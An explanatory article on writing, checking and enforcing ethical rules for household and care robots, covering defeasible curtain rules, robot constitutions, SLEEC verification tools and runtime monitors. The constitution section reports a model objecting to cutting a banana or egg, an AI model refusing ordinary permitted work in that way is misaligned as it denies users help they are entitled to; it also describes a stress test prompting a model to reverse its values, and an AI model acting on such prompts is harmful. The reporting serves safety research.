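A robot may have to work out whether a whole set of rules obliges it to do something. Troquard and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the set of rules grows, and one exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

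The proof shows that even very simple rules can encode 3-SAT, a famous hard problem. 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions, each of the form "x or y or z", can all be true together. The rule "if not x, then z, unless y" means the same as "x or y or z". A list of 1,000 such conditions therefore becomes 1,000 rules with one exception each, so a fast way to reason about the rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

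This result matters less for a robot at work than for people who want to check a large set of rules against every possible situation before use. In the proof, the same statement can be a condition in one rule and a duty in another. But if the robot has observed all the conditions, and the duties are simple actions such as opening the curtains, it only has to find the line of each rule that applies.

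Troquard and colleagues also identify a restricted form that stays fast. Every condition must be a negation, and every duty must be a positive action. Engineers can often put rules in this form by renaming facts, for example by replacing "distressed" with "not calm". Renaming fails if one rule has an exception for people who are calm and another has one for people who aren't.

### When the user wants the curtains open anyway

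Suppose Ana is undressed and calm. She knows that the neighbours might see her, doesn't care, and wants some sunlight. The rule makes the robot refuse unless she becomes highly distressed. This gives a calm, considered decision less weight than a sign of panic. Users may also learn that getting upset makes the robot obey.

The rule needs another exception, which can use the letter *c*: the user is able to make this decision, knows that people might see in, and still wants the curtains open. Adding "unless *c*, in which case open them" to the end of the rule wouldn't work. The robot would consider it only if Ana was already highly distressed, so it would still refuse her while she was calm. The exception has to go alongside distress, with ∨ meaning "or":

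- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬(h ∨ c) → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ (h ∨ c) → o

The robot's explanation also has to change. In Townsend and colleagues' version, the robot tells the user that the curtains can't open while the user is undressed. That would no longer be true. The robot could instead tell Ana that people might see her and ask whether she wants the curtains open anyway. If she says yes, *c* becomes true and the robot opens them. Ana could also give permission in advance so that the robot doesn't have to ask every morning.

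Troquard and colleagues use advance permission in a rule for a waiting room. A machine normally calls people in order. If the next person has agreed to let blind people go first, and a blind person further back has agreed to accept the offer, the machine calls the blind person instead and thanks the one who gave up their turn. The same rule covers everyone, but its exception applies only to people who have agreed to it.

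The rule also fails when Ana is dressed but Ben is changing in the same room. If Ana gives the order, the robot opens the curtains, because *d* describes only the user who gave it. *d* should mean that everyone in the room is dressed, and *c* should require permission from each person who isn't.

The exception for distress is harder to judge. It now matters mainly for someone who can't make the decision, such as a person with advanced dementia. Opening the curtains might calm them but would also expose them to the street. The robot could first offer a dressing gown, turn off the lights or call the support team without video. The people who care for the user should decide beforehand whether it should ever open the curtains, based on who can see in.

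The measures behind the rule need the same scrutiny. The rule uses "third floor or above" to mean "nobody can see in", but people could see in from another tower across the street. A camera that checks whether Ana is undressed has to film her, which threatens her privacy in another way. A dressing robot might avoid this by keeping track of which clothes it has put on her.

### Robot constitutions

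Writing every rule this carefully takes a lot of work. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that an AI model reads before it judges what the robot should do. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had AI models write most of the rules. They started with photographs of homes and offices. A model suggested a change that would make a scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the photograph. The model then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for the robot in that scene, and rules against the undesirable ones.

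Another program combined the rules and left out those that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. The team also had a model look for situations in which following a rule would be wrong, amend the rule to cover them, and repeat this up to ten times. For example, a robot that may never injure a human can't perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm instead.

The team compared 339 constitutions, including human-written ones such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They measured how often a model's judgment of an instruction matched people's. The model made each judgment twice, once normally and once with a prompt to reverse its ideas of good and bad while still obeying the constitution.

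| Rules the model read | Normal | Ideas of good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best constitution helped most when the model's own judgment was unreliable. In normal use it added only about four points, and the words "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3%. The comparison with no rules is also imperfect, because the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable when it had no constitution, but whether the instruction broke the constitution when it had one. The best constitution was about 300,000 characters long, which is more than most households would read. One with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters came close, averaging 82.3%.

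Constitutions cover far more situations than the curtain rule, but they are less precise. One of the generated constitutions includes rules to follow instructions carefully and to respect the privacy of others. Both apply when Ana asks the robot to open the curtains while Ben is changing, and neither has priority. The model has to choose between them, and nobody can predict its choice from the text.

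| | Curtain rule | Robot constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One instruction, with the exceptions its writers thought of | Almost any instruction |
| Precision | The same facts always lead to the same duty | Depends on how a model interprets general wording |
| Checking | A program can go through every combination of facts | People can read the rules and test examples |

A model can misinterpret the rules in its constitution. In a live test, one correctly objected to using a knife on a person's hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana, which it classified as fragile, and an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues point out that some people would agree about the egg. The model's output included the rule it was applying, so a person could correct the wording. The researchers recommend that people review and edit generated constitutions for each setting,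 and they don't intend theirs for uses that need safety guarantees.

More precise wording doesn't solve the problem if the model misjudges what it sees. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models exact physical limits, such as a maximum weight for each arm, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Across 164 pairs of pictures and limits, the models broke the limits 38.6% to 75% of the time. Training a model to reason about the limits before answering reduced the errors. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant further gains in following safety instructions, and that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear.

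Such improvements would also help with the curtain rule, since the robot has to recognise whether someone is undressed. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, which describes an earlier model, tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare. Helping a frail person dress could easily count as such work.

A household can use both kinds of rules. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Exact rules make sense for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious and the robot can observe the relevant facts, and a constitution can guide the rest.

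People can also turn ordinary sentences into exact rules. *LabGuard* (2026) does this for laboratory robots, matching each of 203 safety rules to a formal condition, a severity level and a type of intervention so that software can monitor the rule while the robot works. Most household rules would be harder to convert, because a sensor can measure a flask's temperature much more easily than a person's distress.

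### Can a list of exceptions ever be complete?

The curtain rule started with no exceptions and has gained several, and more are easy to imagine. Ana might ask for the curtains to be opened while she is talking in her sleep, or while a stranger is looking through the window. Moral particularists argue that such lists never end. In their view, a fact that favours an action in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Ana's request is normally a reason to open the curtains, but it isn't one if she is asleep.

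Townsend and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Horty's work on reasoning with exceptions. Horty doubts that anyone could write out a rule with all its exceptions, let alone learn it or reason with it. Alan Turing likewise thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend the opposite view, that a limited set of principles can be enough. A principle can cover all of its exceptions in one clause, roughly as in "open the curtains when the user asks, unless something about the situation defeats that reason". This may describe how a thoughtful carer behaves, but it doesn't help a robot much, because no sensor can detect whether something about the situation defeats the reason.

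Townsend and colleagues accept that they can't complete the list. They treat each rule as defeasible, meaning it holds unless a good reason against it turns up. People can then add that reason as a new exception, so the rules reflect what their writers have learned so far.

That answer works well for the people who write the rules, but it helps the robot less. In the logical version, if Ana asks and everyone is dressed, the robot must open the curtains, and no other fact can cancel that duty unless the rule mentions it. So the robot will open the curtains even if there is a stranger at the window, until somebody changes the rule.

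The objection also applies to other methods. A learned score also comes from a limited number of examples, and a constitution relies on a model's judgment to fill the gaps. People can at least correct a written rule, but until they do, the robot needs a fallback for situations that look unfamiliar. For example, it can leave the curtains as they are and ask.

AI models can help by suggesting cases that a rule doesn't cover before they come up in real life. But the results from Sermanet and colleagues are a reason not to let a model change the rules by itself. Five rounds of automatic amendments raised the average score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's three laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

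## Checking the rules and the design before use

Two rules can each make sense and still leave a robot with no way to obey both. Engineers can look for such faults before anyone relies on the robot, and then check whether its planned software would follow the rules. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate both steps with ALMI, a prototype care robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help in an emergency. Three of its rules are:

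| Rule | When this happens | The robot must | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind them later |
| Smoke | The smoke alarm sounds | Call for help within 2 minutes | None |
| Fall | The user is on the floor | Call for help within 4 minutes | If the user doesn't assent, don't call for 4 minutes |

Calinescu and colleagues set the ban on calling at 4 minutes in their table of rules but at 3 minutes in their text. The worked examples use 4 minutes.

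The three rules can leave the robot stuck during a fire, deny help to an unconscious person and let the user miss a meal, yet a group of carers and lawyers might well approve them all.

### Four faults in a set of rules

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot will break a rule whatever it does next | The user falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm sounds |
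| Redundancy | Other rules already guarantee everything this rule requires | Someone adds a rule to call for help within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something people want to prevent | The user is occupied at mealtime and never hears about the meal |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules forbid something the robot is meant to do | An unconscious user gets no help |

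*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines these faults in terms of possible histories. A history lists each event, when it happens and the values of the robot's measures at that time, such as whether the user is occupied. Let L be the set of all histories that break no rule.

- There is a conflict if the events so far have broken no rule, but no continuation of them belongs to L.
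- A rule is redundant if removing it leaves L unchanged.
- The rules are insufficient if L contains a history in which a particular harm happens.
- The rules are over-restrictive if L contains no history in which the robot achieves a particular purpose.

A program can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. For the other two faults, people first have to say which harms worry them and what the robot is for.

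Redundant rules do no damage while the robot is working, but they may conflict if someone later changes only one of them. For example, the household might change the smoke rule's limit and forget the copy with the 5-minute limit.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains why people should resolve conflicts between rules before they check for insufficiency. If the rules conflict when a fire follows a refused call, L contains no history in which that happens. A search of L for harm during such a fire therefore finds nothing, and the rules pass the test even though the robot can't follow them in that situation.

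### Checking rules two at a time

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) present SLEEC-TK in *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification*. The toolkit turns each rule into a process, a small model of the behaviour the rule allows. An event called a "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The toolkit runs two processes side by side and allows an event they share only when both can perform it. A program called a model checker then searches every state the pair can reach for one in which no event can happen.

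For ALMI, the toolkit only has to compare the smoke rule with the fall rule, since both concern calls for help and the meal rule shares no events with either. Here is how they conflict:

| Minute | What happens | May the robot call for help? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and doesn't assent to a call | No, until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | It must call by minute 3, but the ban still applies |
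| 3 | The smoke rule's deadline arrives | It must call now, and it must not |
| 4 | The ban ends | Yes, but a minute too late |

At minute 3, the smoke process requires a call before any more time passes, but the fall process forbids one. The model checker reports this dead end and the events that led to it. The same conflict occurs whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If the alarm sounds two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot can wait for the ban to end at minute 4 and still call before its deadline at four and a half minutes.

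Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to 1 minute. With this change, if an alarm follows the fall, the robot always has at least a minute in which it may call.

However, the shorter ban doesn't help if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, which gives the robot until minute 2 to call. At minute 1.5, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help. The refusal bans calls until minute 2.5, so the robot misses its deadline. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in rules for a firefighting drone. One rule gave the drone a minute to fly home when its battery ran low. Thirteen seconds into that minute, its alarm sounded and triggered another rule, which forbade it to fly home for five minutes, so it could not obey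 both.

A more complete fix for the fall rule would keep the 1-minute ban and add that a refusal doesn't ban calls if the smoke alarm has already sounded. Neither change is enough alone. The added condition wouldn't lift a ban that began before the alarm sounded.

Checking rules in pairs can miss faults that involve three rules. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. A second rule requires it to signal at once that it will open them, with the same exception, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone.

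Measures can also cause the model checker to miss faults, because it needs a limited range for every number. If the engineer sets the temperature range at 0 to 35 degrees, the checker won't find a conflict that arises only at 40.

### Checking the whole set at once

LEGOS-SLEEC, built by Feng and colleagues, translates all the rules into logic and checks whether any history could make them true together with some further statement, which is called a satisfiability check. To test whether a rule is redundant, the tool looks for a history that breaks that rule while obeying the others. If none exists, the rule is redundant.

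The over-restrictive fall rule shows why purposes matter. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot's measure for assent reads "no" and the rule forbids a call for 4 minutes. Suppose the rule writers state that one purpose is for the robot to call for help within 4 minutes when the user is on the floor and can't respond. LEGOS-SLEEC looks for a history that achieves this purpose and obeys the fall rule, but none exists.

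Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by adding a measure of whether the user is responsive. The new rule also includes the shorter ban:

> When the user is on the floor, call for help within 4 minutes, unless the user is responsive and does not assent, in which case do not call for 1 minute.

| Does the user assent? | Is the user responsive? | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
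| Yes | Yes | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| No | Yes | Don't call for 4 minutes | Don't call for 1 minute |
| No | No | Don't call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The robot now needs a new ability. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use its camera and microphone to check for a response.

The middle row still leaves people to decide what the robot should do once the minute is up, because the rule then neither requires a call for help nor forbids one. A robot that calls after 61 seconds against the user's wishes obeys the rule, and so does one that never calls. If the user is a competent adult who has slipped and wants to get up unaided, one minute is a very short time for the robot to respect their refusal.

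The meal rule has the opposite problem, because it permits too much. It lets the robot postpone the reminder but doesn't say for how long, and no other rule applies once the robot has postponed it. Someone who knows the user might state this concern: it is mealtime, the user is occupied, and an hour later the robot still hasn't told them about the meal. LEGOS-SLEEC would then look for a history that includes this and breaks no rule, and it would easily find one:

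- **Minute 0:** It is time for lunch. The user is occupied, so the robot postpones the reminder.
- **Minute 60:** The robot hasn't mentioned lunch.

An extra rule would close the gap: "When the robot postpones a meal reminder, it tells the user about the meal within 30 minutes." This rule has no exception for a user who is still occupied. If the household added an exception that let the robot postpone again, the robot could keep postponing all day. The household therefore has to decide that a missed meal is worse than an interruption.

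The two tools also treat a response with no time limit differently. LEGOS-SLEEC requires the robot to postpone the reminder immediately, while SLEEC-TK sets no deadline, so the robot could put off even the decision to postpone. Writing "postpone the reminder within 10 minutes" removes the ambiguity, and the user then hears about lunch within 40 minutes.

LEGOS-SLEEC checks for situations in which other rules block a rule's response at the moment that rule applies. It can miss conflicts in which the response is possible at first but every way of continuing eventually breaks a rule.

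### Checking the robot's design

Even consistent rules are of little use if the robot's software doesn't follow them. Engineers can draw the software's design in RoboChart, a notation that shows a robot's states, the transitions between them and their time limits. A program turns the drawing into the same kind of process that SLEEC-TK uses for rules, and the model checker compares the two. The checker goes through every history the design can produce, ignoring events the rule doesn't mention, such as fetching pasta. The design passes if the rule allows everything that remains.

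Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for ALMI in which the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The check against the original fall rule fails and produces a counterexample, in which each tock is one minute:

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is mealtime and the user is free, so the robot tells them |
| 1 | The robot starts fetching ingredients, and the user falls |
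| 4 | The robot abandons the fetching task |
| 6 | The user assents, and the robot calls for help |

The call comes five minutes after the fall, one minute late. The rest of this history looks right, since the robot stops what it is doing, gets the user's agreement and calls. An ordinary test could easily miss the fault if the user fell while the robot was idle.

The engineers now know which delay to remove. Dropping the task after two minutes instead of three would be just enough in this history, but would leave no time to spare if the user took longer to answer. It would be safer for the robot to drop the ingredients as soon as it detected a fall. Once the design passes, other tools can automatically generate code from the RoboChart model, which avoids the errors a programmer might make when copying it by hand.

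Getir Yaman and colleagues checked two other designs in this way. The firefighting drone broke one of two rules. The rule required it to sound its alarm if its battery ran low when the temperature was high and a person was nearby, but it flew home instead. This check took 14 seconds.

The other design was for a robot that helps people dress, and it broke one of five rules. That rule gave the robot one minute to reach the support team after a fall, provided the user had agreed to a call. But another rule banned the call for two minutes if the robot had just abandoned an attempt to dress the user, so that the user could agree to try again. The check took 863 seconds.

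A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict and agreed to relax it. This fix is questionable because a person who has fallen has to wait in case they want to resume dressing. The robot's published rule on falls also requires help within a minute, so a slower design would seem to break that rule instead. Adding an exception for falls to the dressing rule would avoid both problems.

### How the tools perform on larger sets of rules

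| Rule set | Method | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Insufficiencies | Over-restrictive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | Pairs | 17 | 8 | 22 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dressing robot | Pairs | 21 | 3 | 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ALMI | Whole set | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine systems, including ALMI | Whole set | 233 | 20 | 8 | 38 | 2 |

Experts confirmed that all the conflicts and redundancies in the first two rows were real. Many had simple causes. Several people had written similar rules for the drone, and some of the dressing robot's rules conflicted because their writers had used different names for the same ability. After repairs, the drone had 9 rules and the dressing robot had 16.

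The nine systems in the last row range from a driver-monitoring system to a drone that detects tree diseases. The people who wrote the rules included a lawyer, an ethicist, a philosopher, a psychologist and several engineers, and they had already reviewed the rules by hand. The conflicts they missed each involved two or three rules and arose only in narrow circumstances, which helps to explain the oversight. The rule writers thought that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least ten hours.

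LEGOS-SLEEC also reported six insufficiencies that people dismissed because the concerns behind them were too general. They resolved the real faults mostly by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%).

These results are good evidence that the tools find faults that careful people overlook, but they don't show how many faults the tools miss. The people who wrote and judged the rules for the nine systems also co-authored the paper, though they worked separately from those who built the tool.

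Other researchers have also found LEGOS-SLEEC useful. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applied it to a system that monitors patients' vital signs, and identified a conflict between two rules. When a patient's consent changes during outdoor monitoring, one rule requires the system to stop and the other requires it to continue.

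LEGOS-SLEEC took about 20 to 50 seconds per system on a laptop. Checking pairs of the dressing robot's rules took up to 2,300 seconds (about 38 minutes) on a large server. The rule sets differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the pairwise method clearly slows down when rules have long deadlines. The robot's measures can change at every unit of time, so each extra unit adds many more states to explore. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made all the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on the full set of 21 rules didn't finish within six hours.

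People also have to understand the results. An early version of LEGOS-SLEEC explained a conflict in ALMI's rules by listing the values of 15 measures, only three of which helped. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a new version that shows only the relevant measures. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved faults faster with it. However, each of them used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also completed rules as they typed, so the clearer explanations may account for only part of the gain. For the pairwise method, *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents a language-model assistant that explains the model checker's counterexamples to people without technical training.

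### What a proof leaves out

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents what the person asked for. A design that ignores every refusal after 60 seconds would pass a model checker because the repaired fall rule allows it, but the check doesn't cover whether the user would approve of the design.

The check also covers only rules about things the design can do. Getir Yaman and colleagues could test the drone's design against 2 of its 9 repaired rules, and the dressing robot's against 5 of 16. The rest involved abilities that the experts had imagined for future versions. Anyone who reports that a design "passes" should therefore say how many rules they could test.

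Another assumption is that the robot can read any measure immediately. This is reasonable for a thermometer, but to find out whether a user assents, the robot has to reach them, ask and wait for an answer. The user may say no at first, then change their mind after finding they can't get up. The fall rule treats assent as a single reading, so the people writing it need to specify what the robot should do if the answer changes.

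The proof also starts from the event "the user is on the floor", not from the fall itself. If the user falls behind the sofa and the camera misses it, the rule never applies and the robot doesn't call, even though its design is correct. *Safe-ROS* (2025) notes that model checking of this kind can't fully verify components that work with probabilities, such as those that process camera images.

Finally, a proof applies only to the design that the engineers checked. Getir Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify a system before use if it keeps learning afterwards. If ALMI learned from months of uneventful cooking to finish fetching the pasta before reacting to anything else, the original proof would no longer apply, and the household could not tell from the proof that ALMI's behaviour had changed.

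## Keeping the robot to its rules in operation

ALMI's meal rule requires the robot to tell its user about a meal unless the user is occupied. Engineers can prove before use that the robot's design follows this rule, but the proof assumes that the robot correctly judges whether the user is occupied. In a home, that judgement comes from a detector, a program trained on examples to recognise something in camera images, sound or other data, and detectors make mistakes.

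Suppose the user has 90 meals a month and is occupied at 27 of them. The detector is right 90% of the time, whether the user is occupied or free.

| | Detector reads "occupied" | Detector reads "free" |
|---|---|---|
| User is occupied (27 meals) | 24.3 correct postponements | 2.7 wrong interruptions |
| User is free (63 meals) | 6.3 needless postponements | 56.7 correct reminders |

Even if engineers have verified every rule, the robot wrongly interrupts about 3 times a month. It also needlessly postpones about 6 times a month, which is about one in five of its postponements.

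### Choosing which mistakes the robot makes

Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, and the robot treats the user as occupied if the score is above a threshold. Moving the threshold trades one mistake for the other, as these invented figures show:

| Threshold | Occupied meals it recognises | Free meals it recognises | Wrong interruptions a month | Needless postponements a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
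| 0.3 | 97% | 75% | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 97% | 6.8 | 1.9 |

If a wrong interruption is five times as bad as a late reminder, the two lower thresholds are equally good. If the reverse is true, as it may be for someone with diabetes, 0.7 is clearly best. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the robot needs a better detector or another source of information, such as a calendar.

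A monthly average can also hide mistakes that are concentrated in one activity. If the detector never recognises that someone praying is occupied, all the wrong interruptions may happen during prayer. Engineers should therefore count mistakes separately for each activity, and can then use the counts to assess the whole robot. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) combines a table of a detector's mistakes with a model of the controller to analyse how well the two together meet a specification.

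Some conditions have no sharp boundary to detect. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, treat being dressed as a matter of degree. In their example, a user assigns 0.4 points to a top, 0.5 to trousers or a skirt and 0.8 to a nightgown, and counts as dressed once the total reaches 0.8. A T-shirt with trousers scores 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains, but a T-shirt alone isn't enough. A second T-shirt adds nothing, because only the highest score in each category counts.

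This lets each user decide what "dressed" means. Distress is harder to determine. Assadi and Inverardi infer it from age, heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, but climbing the stairs may raise someone's heart rate as much as being upset does.

### Unknown, outdated and contradictory readings

Sometimes the robot can't tell whether a condition holds. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that a program monitoring a running system usually observes only part of it, so its verdict may be inconclusive. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) therefore gives its monitor of robot software three verdicts: pass, fail and unknown. It warns that a missing response doesn't prove that a component is absent. Similarly, a user may not answer "Are you busy?" because they are busy.

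An unknown reading doesn't always matter. Suppose Ana is highly distressed and asks the robot to open the curtains, but the robot can't tell whether she is dressed. The original curtain rule requires it to open them whether she is or not. The robot needs to ask her or look again only if she is calm.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to safety. Their detector returns a set of possible situations, and they calibrate it so that the set includes the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robot may take only actions that are safe in every situation in the set. That probability holds only if the robot's surroundings resemble the calibration data.

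They tested this with a simulated robot that steers along an airport taxiway. At 95%, the robot succeeded more often than one that relied on a single reading. At 99% and above, it left the taxiway less often, but the sets grew so large that it frequently had no permitted action and got stuck, which made it less likely to finish.

The simplest response is often to look again. In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024), a robot works out a command and sends it to a monitor before acting. If the monitor doesn't approve the command, the robot senses its surroundings again and works out a new one. A household robot needs a limit on how long it can repeat this, or it could keep looking indefinitely. ALMI's meal rule allows ten minutes, so the robot could look again every minute and give the reminder at the end of that time if it still doesn't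 know.

People can also reduce the number of unknowns by stating assumptions, for example that the user is occupied whenever the bathroom door is locked. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows that such assumptions can give a monitor more precise verdicts when readings are missing or inexact. But a wrong assumption will produce verdicts that are definite and wrong, so the household should be able to see the list of assumptions.

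A reading can also be out of date. Many robots run on ROS 2, software for passing messages between a robot's parts. According to ROS's *Quality of Service settings*, engineers can set how often messages should arrive and how old a message may be when it arrives. ROS 2 silently drops messages that are too old. If the rest of the software keeps the last value it received, a camera fault at noon could leave the user marked "free" all afternoon. Each reading should therefore change to "unknown" after a set time.

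The right limit varies widely. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. The limits below are only illustrative:

| Measure | Time limit | What to do when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| User is on the floor | 1 second | Look again immediately |
| User is occupied | 1 minute | Look again, and give the reminder at the deadline |
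| User's glucose is low | 15 minutes | Take a new reading or tell the nurse |
| User consents to sharing medical data | 30 days | Stop sharing until the user renews consent |

If a user withdraws consent before the 30 days end, the withdrawal should take effect at once. The limit only determines when the robot must ask again.

Readings may also contradict each other. A smartwatch might indicate that the user is asleep while the microphone picks up their voice. The conflict may come from a faulty sensor or from messages that arrived in the wrong order. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) cites monitoring methods for conflicting records and out-of-order data. If the robot can't resolve the conflict, it should treat the measure as unknown. Defaulting to the newest reading would be risky because it may come from the faulty sensor.

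### How SLEEC@run.time enforces the rules

Even with good readings, something has to make the robot act on its rules. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer that runs alongside a robot's own software. It repeats four steps whenever a condition changes:

1. **Monitor:** turn sensor data into conditions. For example, a room at 26°C or above is "too warm".
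2. **Analyse:** run the rules to see which ones apply.
3. **Plan:** list the actions that those rules require.
4. **Execute:** turn the actions into tasks and send them to the robot, which puts them ahead of its earlier plans.

The robot should change tasks only when it can do so safely. If it is carrying hot soup, it should put the soup down before it does anything else.

The rules are written as an abstract state machine, a mathematical description of a system's states and changes that a computer can run directly. The model that people check for errors therefore also controls the robot. It can also include conditions that must always hold, such as never requiring the robot to open and close a door at the same time.

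De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes follow a strict diet and exercise plan. The rules can change the robot's actions in several ways:

- **Delay:** wait one minute before showing the next exercise.
- **Replace:** if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes and has low glucose, bring an approved snack and inform the nurse instead of explaining why they can't eat.
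- **Block:** refuse to share a patient's data without consent, and explain why.

Some rules have a scope, which limits them to a particular time or setting. The exercise rule applies only during training, and others only at mealtime, from 12:30 to 1:00 p.m. The model adds the scope to the rule's first condition, so the exercise rule begins "if it is training time and the patient is not exercising".

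Fixed mealtimes can cause problems near their start and end. Suppose a patient's training runs late and they ask for lunch at 1:05. If both rules use the same definition of mealtime, the robot will explain why they can't eat, even though they haven't had lunch.

### An exercise rule with three exceptions

The exercise rule begins with a default: if the patient isn't exercising, show the next exercise after one minute. Its three exceptions, in order, are:

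1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, encourage them.
2. If the robot has already encouraged them, ask on its screen how they want to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, tell the patient that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

The enforcer uses Troquard and colleagues' interpretation of "unless", so it checks each exception only if all the earlier ones apply.

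| Fewer repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | No | Encourages the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks how they want to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourages the patient |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Shows the next exercise after a minute |

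The last two rows are alarming because a patient who finishes every repetition and then has chest pain gets another exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would try encouragement before interrupting the session, and they acknowledge that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe problems. But then the patient's safety depends on software outside the rules. A separate rule that takes priority over this one would be safer, as with the fire warning.

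The order also increases the effect of detector errors. The robot alerts the nurse only if it recognises all four conditions, including that the patient has stopped exercising. If it recognises each one 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it sends the alert in only 66% (0.9⁴) of the cases that call for it. A separate rule with a single condition would raise this to 90%.

One of the mealtime rules has a similar gap. Under this rule, the robot alerts the nurse to a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk gets a reminder to eat.

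### What the experts and the tests showed

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts in turn about the rules, revising them as they went. The experts generally found the rules correct and effective. One suggested a new rule for patients who complain of being tired, and another helped split the rule for starting a session into smaller ones. The experts disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or simply follows the law.

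All four interviewees were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. No patients, nurses or dietitians took part, so the interviews are weak evidence that the rules would suit a real rehabilitation centre.

The researchers then ran 750 simulated tests with random values for the conditions, and the enforcer chose the expected action every time. This is strong evidence that it carries out the rules as written. But the tests set each condition directly instead of using a detector, so they don't cover mistakes like those at the 90 meals. The expected actions also came from the rules, so a badly written rule would pass.

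The enforcer added an average of 76 milliseconds, and at most 104, between a change in the conditions and the robot receiving its instruction. Running the nine rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that. The rules have 23 clauses, counting each default and each exception as one, and the time to run them grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Running a synthetic set about as large as a published set of 39 rules for a car took about 15 milliseconds.

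These delays are too short for a patient to notice. Recognising the situation can take much longer. The navigation robot, for example, needed almost ten seconds to describe a scene.

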